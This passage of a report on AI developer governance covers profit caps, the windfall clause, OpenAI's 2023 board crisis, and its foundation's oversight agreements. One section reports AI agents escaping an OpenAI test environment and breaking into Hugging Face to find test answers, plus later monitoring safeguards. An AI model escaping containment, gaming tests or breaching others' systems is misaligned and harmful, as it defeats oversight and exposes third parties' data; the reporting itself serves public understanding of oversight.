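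| | No regulation | 10% allowed return | Cheapest way to produce the regulated output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | $487 million | $1,000 million | $866 million |
| Yearly labour cost | $39 million | $60 million | $69 million |
| Yearly cost of labour and capital | $78 million | $140 million | $139 million |
| Yearly revenue | $104 million | $160 million | – |
| Profit after the cost of capital | $26 million | $20 million | – |

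The regulated firm uses $134 million more capital than it needs, but it saves on labour, so the waste is only about 1% of its yearly costs. Customers are still better off than without regulation because the price is about 13% lower. The waste could be much greater with a different production process or a larger gap between the allowed return (s) and the cost of capital (r).

Economists have tested the prediction many times, mostly on American power companies, with mixed results. Three early studies supported it: Léon Courville's *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry* (1974), Robert Spann's *Rate of Return Regulation and Efficiency in Production* (1974) and H. Craig Petersen's *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects* (1975). William Boyes's *An Empirical Examination of the Averch-Johnson Effect* (1976) found no such bias. These tests depend on estimates of each firm's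 cost of capital and production process, and modest errors in either can hide the effect or make it appear where there is none.

The model also leaves out how regulators work in practice. Paul Joskow pointed out in *Inflation and Environmental Concern* (1974) that they reviewed prices at intervals rather than holding companies to a fixed return from year to year. A company that cut its costs between reviews could keep the savings, which gave it a reason to avoid waste.

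Later researchers had better comparisons, because some states stopped regulating power plants' returns while others continued. Meredith Fowlie, in *Emissions Trading, Electricity Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement* (2010), found that plants in deregulated markets were less likely to choose capital-intensive ways of cutting pollution. Steve Cicala's *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* (2015) found a similar result for sulphur controls. Both results fit the theory, but they cover only pollution-control equipment and do not show that utilities overspend on everything.

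### A percentage cap on an AI developer

Suppose a charter allowed an AI developer to earn 15% a year on its invested capital, and that capital cost 10% a year to raise. A new $10 billion data centre would raise the permitted profit by $1.5 billion a year, $500 million more than the annual cost of financing it. Spending the same money on researchers' salaries or on renting computing power from a cloud company would not raise the permitted profit. A developer at its limit would therefore have a reason to own more chips than it needed and to neglect research into more efficient methods. This would undermine a cap meant to reduce the pressure to build ever larger systems.

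As with OpenAI's cap, none of this would happen until the limit was binding. Competition would also restrain the waste. A utility can usually pass the cost of an unneeded plant on to its captive customers, but an AI developer that tried this might lose customers to a rival. However, a state utility regulator can refuse to count wasteful investments, and a private charter would have no one to do this unless its drafters appointed someone.

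A fixed multiple like OpenAI's mostly avoids this problem, because the cap on an investor's returns does not depend on whether the company buys chips or hires staff. Buying hardware with revenue or borrowed money does not raise the cap, and only new investment creates new capped claims.

Capping returns at a fixed multiple has the drawback of rewarding speed. A hundredfold return equals about 58% a year if it arrives after ten years and about 17% if it takes thirty. Investors who expect to reach the cap either way cannot increase their total by waiting, so they want the money as early as possible. Raising the cap each year, as OpenAI reportedly planned to do, would reduce that pressure but leave less for the public.

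### The windfall clause

A third kind of limit could be based on the size of a developer's profit relative to the world economy. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI developers voluntarily sign a binding contract to donate part of any extreme profits from advanced AI. It suggests a rough threshold of annual profits equal to 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The money would go to a body that spent it for the common good, for example by supporting people who had lost their jobs to automation.

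A shorter paper with the same title, by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), proposed rates that work like income tax brackets:

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this bracket owed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a developer earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of the year's profit.

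The windfall clause always lets the developer keep at least half of any extra profit, so it is much gentler than OpenAI's cap, which would eventually have sent every further dollar to the nonprofit. The developer's share is deliberate, because a firm that gains nothing from further profit has more reason to hide it. The clause also doesn't reward developers for owning surplus equipment.

The paper estimated the cost of signing in 2019 for a company that had a 1% chance of reaching such profits and would then owe $488.12 billion every year. Discounted at roughly 10% a year, the expected cost was about $650 million. The paper compared this with the $414 million that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away that year. The comparison makes the clause look more expensive than it is, because the $650 million covers the whole commitment, not one year of giving. The low cost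 supports the legal case for signing, because American courts judge a corporate gift by its expected cost when the directors approved it.

One objection is that governments should tax such profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but note that a clause needs only a company's consent, while a new tax needs a political majority. A clause could also send money abroad, whereas a tax mainly benefits the country that collects it.

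Evasion is a harder objection to answer. The 2019 paper concedes that developers might use contractual loopholes or creative accounting, or might openly break the promise, and that careful drafting would solve only part of the problem. The definition of profit is an obvious weak point, because a developer that spent nearly all its revenue on research would report little profit and owe little, however dominant it became.

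A windfall clause also needs someone who can sue to enforce it. The 2020 proposal makes the body that distributes the money a party to the contract, which gives it legal standing and a strong reason to sue. But the two parties can usually agree to change the contract, and a distributor under the developer's influence might accept worse terms. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares English law with that of Delaware and concludes that several differences could make a clause difficult to enforce in the United Kingdom. It also asks whether a developer could avoid the obligation by paying dividends first. And a company that earned several per cent of world output might have enough political power to resist a court order.

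No AI developer has publicly signed a windfall clause. OpenAI helped fund the 2020 report, whose lead author had an OpenAI email address, but relied on its own cap instead. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away much of their wealth, but that pledge binds them as individuals and does not commit the company's profits.

The low expected cost makes the lack of signatories harder to explain. Developers may see little benefit in signing, or worry that investors would prefer a rival that had not signed. They may also have thought a windfall much more likely than 1%. Under the paper's other assumptions, a 10% chance would raise the expected cost to about $6.5 billion, so the promise will be far more expensive for a developer that waits until enormous profits look plausible.

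## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

Caps and windfall clauses determine who receives a developer's money, but someone still has to decide what the developer builds and who runs it. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's board had that authority. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving.

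### The board's powers and its stated reason

The board had a strong formal position. OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and noted that its independent directors, a majority of the board, held no equity. Unlike directors of an ordinary company, OpenAI's directors had no fiduciary duty to investors, meaning no legal obligation to act in their interests (Fortune, 2023), so they could make a decision that risked losing hundreds of employees. Microsoft had no board seat or vote.

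Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and board chair, were two of the six directors. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These four unanimously agreed to dismiss Altman and also removed Brockman from the board.

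The directors could dismiss Altman only because the board's membership had changed. In sworn testimony from October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but waited until a majority of directors was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That happened after several directors left in quick succession.

In its public statement, the board said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its ability to do its job. The statement gave no examples.

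### From dismissal to reinstatement

On Thursday evening, the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive the next day. She warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news, according to GeekWire. Brockman and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, had resigned by Friday night.

Over the weekend OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. He also described brief talks about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as more open to it, but the talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The board would probably have needed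 Microsoft's consent anyway, because Microsoft could veto major decisions, including mergers.

Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary for Altman within about a day. On Sunday night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly offered to hire Altman and members of his team. GeekWire reports that Microsoft estimated the cost at roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity (stakes they had not yet fully earned). Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, gives a figure of up to $29 billion.

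The board was also losing control of its interim chief executive, Mira Murati. Texts described in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) indicate that she had rehired Altman. The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. They also issued a statement standing by their decision and blaming Altman's "lack of transparency".

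In a letter published on Monday, employees told the directors to resign and reinstate Altman. Otherwise, they said, they might move to Microsoft, which "has assured us there are positions for all OpenAI employees", as quoted in South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* (2023). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati's name came first on the letter. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

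Money as well as loyalty may have influenced the letter. Investors had been negotiating to buy existing shares at an $86 billion valuation, and Fortune's *In the battle to bring Altman back to OpenAI* (2023) noted that investors' leverage came mostly through the employees. Fortune (2023) also reported, without naming its source, that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter.

Altman and the directors settled on Tuesday. Altman and Taylor, in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, set out the terms:

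- Altman returned as chief executive, and he and Brockman stayed off the board.
- Bret Taylor became chair, joined by former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. D'Angelo kept his seat.
- Microsoft gained an observer on the board, without a vote.
- The new board would oversee an independent review of the events.

Microsoft executives commented by text message on possible OpenAI directors. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* (2026) reports that Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's views. Musk's lawyers argued that the messages showed how much influence Microsoft had despite having no formal role.

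The old board won concessions in return for its seats. Investors and staff could not vote the directors out, so Altman needed the directors' agreement to get his job back. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers "too risky", and Altman called the arrangement "bullshit" but accepted it to save the company. He also had to accept an investigation and the loss of his own board seat.

### What later evidence added

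The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had rushed, had not warned key stakeholders, and had given Altman no chance to respond.

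OpenAI never published the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, owed their board seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. Altman rejoined the board after the review.

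Toner gave examples of what the directors had meant by a lack of candour in a 2024 podcast interview, which the forum post *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)* quotes at length. She said that Altman:

- did not tell the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so directors learned of it on Twitter;
- did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company;
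- gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes several times;
- lied to other directors to push Toner off the board after she published a paper that displeased him.

Altman disputes the general charge. He told the court in 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He said the board had discussed building a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he had probably not emailed it about ChatGPT's release. Shivon Zilis, another former director, who now works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. A comment on the forum post adds that the underlying model had been publicly available since March 2022, so staff may not have thought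 the launch important enough to report. This weakens the ChatGPT example. Toner's claim about safety processes is more serious, because a board cannot supervise work if it receives inaccurate information about it.

That claim also seems to conflict with WilmerHale's finding, but both can be true. The directors may have considered no particular product unsafe and still have concluded that they could not rely on what Altman told them about safety. The dismissal would then have been a dispute about oversight, and safety would have been one of the subjects on which the board felt misled.

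Executives' testimony supports some of the directors' concerns but weakens the case for how they acted. Murati testified that Altman had at times been deceptive and was "creating chaos", but that she wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner said Murati's complaints had been a significant factor in the decision, and criticised her for not telling staff so. She said Murati had waited to see how events would turn out, without realising that she could determine them herself.

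Sutskever had written the board a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and that he had not checked her account with several of the people involved because "it didn't occur to me". He said that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, but he did not say that his view of Altman had changed.

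All of these witnesses had a personal interest in the matter. Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Toner had lost her board seat because of the decision she was defending. The jury decided Musk's case on timing, so it did not resolve the differences in their testimony.

### Authority and bargaining power

The board had the formal authority to dismiss Altman without anyone else's approval, but it needed bargaining power to keep OpenAI running without him. The directors could withhold only Altman's job, while the employees could resign and Microsoft could hire them.

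Microsoft's offer mattered so much because it could make resigning financially safer than staying. An engineer might have an unvested stake that would be worth $2 million if OpenAI held together and nothing if most of the staff left. Without an outside offer, the engineer would give up the stake by resigning. If Microsoft promised to match it, leaving would bring $2 million whatever the others did, while staying would bring $2 million only if enough colleagues also stayed. Even an engineer who thought the board was right would then have a financial reason to leave.

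Microsoft's estimate of $25 billion came to about $32 million per employee and was nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI. The nonprofit had far too little money to compete, and OpenAI's existing investors wanted Altman back. Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights also made it hard for the board to move to another supplier of computing power.

The directors could also have let the company fail. Murati texted Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits". Some people at OpenAI thought the mission could survive with fewer resources. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified that computing power was needed for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). If the directors were willing to accept a much smaller OpenAI, losing staff and capital was a weaker threat.

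But the people who left would have continued their work at Microsoft, whose directors answer to shareholders. Nadella also testified that Microsoft would keep its position in the technology if OpenAI collapsed, saying "it all just doesn't disappear", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* (2026). If the board had held out, the nonprofit might therefore have lost control of the research without stopping or slowing it.

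### Weak structure or poor preparation

In a 2024 article for The Economist, summarised by Best of AI, Toner and McCauley concluded from their defeat that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives and that governments need to regulate AI. McCauley had joined the board believing that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors".

Nadella blamed the directors instead. He called their handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and said they never gave him a specific reason beyond the public statement. Much evidence supports this view. The directors had not secured the support of their interim chief executive, and they appointed two in three days. They gave staff no examples of the conduct they objected to. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", a serious misjudgement in a company whose main asset was its staff.

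The structure itself caused some of these failures. Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". Consulting Microsoft or senior staff might have produced a better plan, but would also have warned the people most able to block it. A board will find it hard to prepare openly if it depends on its chief executive for information and on the chief executive's allies for money and labour.

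The board's poor preparation probably explains why the opposition was nearly unanimous. With a committed successor and a documented case for the dismissal, the board might have kept enough staff to continue, or at least negotiated from a better position. It would still have lacked capital and an alternative source of computing power. A popular chief executive can threaten to take the staff from any company, not only one controlled by a nonprofit. But an ordinary board can usually ask its shareholders to help pay for a recovery, whereas OpenAI's investors opposed the board.

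The OpenAI case shows that the legal right to dismiss a chief executive does not guarantee control of a company. It does not show how often a nonprofit board would lose such a fight, because we cannot observe what would have happened if the directors had prepared well. The signatures are also an imperfect measure of the employees' resolve. Signing did not commit anyone to leave, and Altman later told staff that "we didn't lose a single employee", so nobody knows how many of the 747 would have left.

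The episode also did not test whether the board could stop a dangerous product. An order to delay one release would have left Altman in his job and the employees' stakes largely intact, giving Microsoft and the staff much less reason to revolt. But the board would have needed to know about the release beforehand, and according to Toner, it did not know in advance that ChatGPT would be released.

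## The OpenAI Foundation and the state attorneys general since 2024

In December 2024, a year after the nonprofit's directors failed to oust Altman, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity that made grants. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, points out that the plan gave this charity no explicit role in AI safety. OpenAI abandoned the plan in May 2025. In the recapitalization of 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the new corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had pressed for the nonprofit to keep control, and each obtained commitments about how that control would work.

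### How two states changed the plan

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people it exists to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies these beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state, where OpenAI is headquartered.

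Jennings opened a review in October 2024, when news of the plan broke, and hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse it. The Markup (2025) reported in January that Bonta had asked OpenAI how it intended to move assets out of the charity. In April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations sent Bonta the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which accused OpenAI of diverting charitable assets to private profit. OpenAI (2025) replied in a letter to Bonta the next month that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations, and that many of the petition's arguments failed when the facts were presented fairly. By then it had announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

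Jennings's office says OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" from the two attorneys general. Both attorneys general have an interest in taking credit, but they did have leverage. SoftBank's full investment depended on OpenAI restructuring by the end of 2025, and a lawsuit from either state could have lasted well beyond that. The states could therefore have cost OpenAI a lot of money without winning in court. They lost that leverage when the recapitalization closed, and their influence has since depended on the terms they negotiated and their ordinary legal powers.

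Experts and advocates quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* called the nonprofit's control under the terms nominal and said there were numerous ways the company could end up making the decisions.

### OpenAI's Class N stock

The foundation's control does not depend on its 26% of the ordinary shares. It comes from a separate holding, OpenAI's Class N stock. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the contract under which Bonta agreed not to oppose the recapitalization, sets out what this stock allows. The foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. In addition, the company needs the foundation's written approval to:

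- change its stated mission or its corporate governance guidelines;
- sell itself or a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, create other shares that can vote on directors;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N stock.

The memorandum describes the foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them, so other shareholders could in principle also have the right to remove directors. This would give them limited influence, because the foundation would still choose the replacements.

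The foundation's board can undo the arrangement, since it alone decides whether to give up the Class N stock. However, it must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days begin only once the notice includes all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review it at the foundation's expense. The state has no veto, so an attorney general who objected to a sale would have about three weeks to persuade the foundation or go to court.

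The state can also monitor OpenAI between such events. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year. The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. San Francisco's Superior Court hears any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Delaware obtained a more general promise of advance notice of significant changes in governance.

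### The Safety and Security Committee

On safety and security, OpenAI's charter overrides a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against its mission. Directors may consider only the mission, so they could not, for example, defend an early release by pointing to an approaching funding round.

The rule is strict, but the charter does not define the safety and security decisions it covers, as the campaigner Catherine Bracy and Orson Aguilar note in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026). Suppose the directors must decide whether to spend six more weeks testing how a chatbot affects anxious teenagers. If this is a safety question, they must ignore the lost revenue, but if it is a question of product quality, they may consider it. Directors can also let money influence a safety decision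 by arguing that OpenAI needs revenue, or a lead over less careful rivals, to achieve its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone.

A committee of the foundation's board oversees how the company handles these questions. The Decoder reported its membership in 2024, after a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety practices. Its chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were the retired general Paul Nakasone, former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman, and Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman. An Associated Press interview with Kolter, published by UNB, describes a remit that runs from weapons of mass destruction to users' mental health. If so, the extra testing for teenagers would be a safety question.

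Under both state agreements, the committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. California also required a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety-related actions. The committee can therefore stop a product without replacing the company's directors or chief executive, which the 2023 board might have had to do if Altman had refused to cooperate.

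The agreements also address the old board's lack of information. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board and committee meetings, and receives everything its directors receive. This should prevent a repeat of the surprise Toner described over ChatGPT's launch. It will not help if staff do not know about a problem or fail to tell the company's directors.

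### Two boards with mostly the same members

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published around the first anniversary of the agreements, reports that nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. When the foundation considers whether to replace the company's directors, most of its own directors are therefore judging themselves. Two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026.

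Both states gave OpenAI a year to have a second director, besides Kolter, who served only on the foundation's board. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had helped develop a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback while working at OpenAI. His appointment met Delaware's requirement for two separate directors. California's text requires "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit) in addition to Kolter. If "current" meant people on the board in October 2025, an existing director should have left the company's board, which would have reduced the overlap between the two boards. The word could also mean anyone serving at the deadline, and the campaigners accept that OpenAI met the requirement.

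The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI board was partly a public relations move, though Christiano is a risky choice for that purpose. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Christiano also joined the Safety and Security Committee. If its four earlier members have all stayed, directors who also serve on the company's board still have a three-to-two majority.

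There is a reasonable case for some overlap between the boards. The 2023 directors misjudged the staff and had trouble getting reliable information, and people who attend both boards' meetings should know the company better. But Kolter can get much of this knowledge through the right to observe meetings, without owing duties to shareholders. The memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training on the duties they owe to each, which can clarify a conflict of interest but not remove it.

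Some directors also have a financial interest in companies that deal with OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* draws several examples from documents in Musk's lawsuit:

- Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in the chip company Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the California agreement.
- Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell OpenAI electricity.
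- Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, is chief executive of Sierra, which is one of OpenAI's business partners.

The campaigners call this a pattern of self-dealing. The holdings alone do not show that OpenAI overpaid or that these directors took part in the decisions, and a fast-growing AI company may have good reasons to buy chips and power from these firms. But the holdings matter for safety decisions, because a director with shares in a chip supplier may gain if OpenAI trains more models and lose if it slows down. D'Angelo was an original member of the committee that can slow it down. The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies and a majority of independent directors on the company's board, but it lets that board decide who is independent.

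### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a testing environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's report on California's later lawsuit, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents gained access to five customer datasets.

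The committee's best-known power, halting releases, was of no use here because OpenAI was still testing the models. The committee also oversees safety in development, so it could have demanded stronger isolation beforehand, but only if it had known that the existing barriers were weak. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs for weeks and discovered the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. If so, Kolter could have attended every board meeting and heard nothing about the attack. TechCrunch reported in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and that OpenAI did not answer a question about his view of them.

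The committee relies on OpenAI's safety staff to find such problems, and many of those who did this work have moved or left. The *OpenAI Report Card* says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but elsewhere it spreads the same four closures over roughly two years, so some of them came before the 2025 agreements. Closing a team does not necessarily end its work. The most troubling closure is the Preparedness team's, which the campaigners date to just before the Hugging Face attack. Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that a senior safety and policy executive also left in July.

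In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to the committee. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said they had acted within the company's norms at the time, and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts. They denied being the source of a leak to the press. They had just lost their jobs, and their account does not settle whether OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them. But if other staff also became afraid to speak openly, the committee would learn less about the risks it is supposed to control.

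The campaigners also say OpenAI removed the word "safety" from its mission statement during the restructuring. The practical effect is uncertain, because the California memorandum preserved the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Jennings's office says that mission includes the safe development of AI.

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes better isolation of test environments and automated monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise should pause the activity.

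### Did the committee ever delay a release?

OpenAI slowed or delayed its models at least twice in 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyberattack capabilities in Astra, its next major model. It slowed development under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for matching safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading lab had previously committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risks.

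OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards models for completing tasks well, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It released Astra in early September with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity, which its *Safety overview* describes. Later that month it held back an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at its tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

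OpenAI gave up time and money in both cases, but nothing it has published shows that the committee delayed or changed either release. In its August post, OpenAI describes the slowdown as its own decision and does not mention the committee. The Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, before the committee gained its current powers. Beaumont attributes the September delay to concerns among OpenAI's researchers.

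Other pressures could also explain the decisions. Fifteen states had demanded answers about Hugging Face by early August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The federal government was designing a process for evaluating new models, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Any AI developer in that position would have had reasons to be careful, whoever controlled its board.

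The committee may still have had an effect. Managers who expect it to reject a model have a reason to delay the model themselves, so the veto can affect releases even if the committee never uses it. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened unless the committee publishes which models it reviewed and what conditions it set. TechCrunch describes the committee as having the final say on releases, which would mean it at least allowed Astra to go ahead.

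The delays also complicate the argument in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, that all three ultimately resolve tensions between mission and money "in favor of financial interest". OpenAI's pause was costly in the short run, so it fits this claim only if the company expected to gain financially later, for instance by avoiding another attack before a share sale. That is plausible, but by the same reasoning almost any prudent decision would count as evidence for the claim.

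### Who can enforce the mission

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to enforce OpenAI's charitable mission. California declined to join the lawsuit in April 2025, and Mathew (2025), in *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that Attorney General Bonta's office did not see how the case served the state's public interest. Musk lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Even if his planned appeal succeeded on the time limit, it would only allow a court to consider that question.

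The two attorneys general are the main outside enforcers of the mission, because the petitioners of 2025 could only ask an attorney general to act and shareholders have little reason to sue a company for earning too much.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the foundation and the company as defendants. The caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. In the introduction, Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by testing dangerous models without proper oversight, but he does not rely there on the 2025 memorandum or charity law. California could have made most of the same case against a company with ordinary shareholders and no foundation.

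This was probably the easier route. To win under charity law, Bonta might have to show that the foundation's directors had betrayed a mission as broad as benefiting all of humanity, and courts usually give directors wide discretion. It is simpler to show that a company promised close monitoring and did not provide it. Bonta could still bring a charity case, because the memorandum reserves all the attorney general's rights.

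The complaint seeks court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, and the profits from any violations. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The penalties would be far larger if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. Otherwise, the orders to change OpenAI's practices are the greater threat.

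OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. In its complaint, however, the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet decided who is right, but the dispute suggests that the meetings promised in 2025 did not give the state the information it wanted about safety incidents.

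Other officials have also used powers that have little to do with OpenAI's charitable status. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general began investigating user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). In August, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack (Alabama Attorney General, 2026), and at least eight states have sued over alleged harm from ChatGPT. The watchdog group Midas Project says OpenAI failed to publish promised risk assessments for its Astra models, which may breach California's AI safety law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

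Charity law might matter more if the foundation tried to give up control, because the attorneys general would receive notice and have a specific transaction to challenge. But California has mixed incentives as an enforcer. The memorandum discusses at length the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the company's commitment to stay there among the concessions Bonta won. A state that wants to keep a large employer may hesitate to enforce the agreement aggressively, although Bonta's lawsuit shows it is willing to confront the company.

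### What a share listing would change

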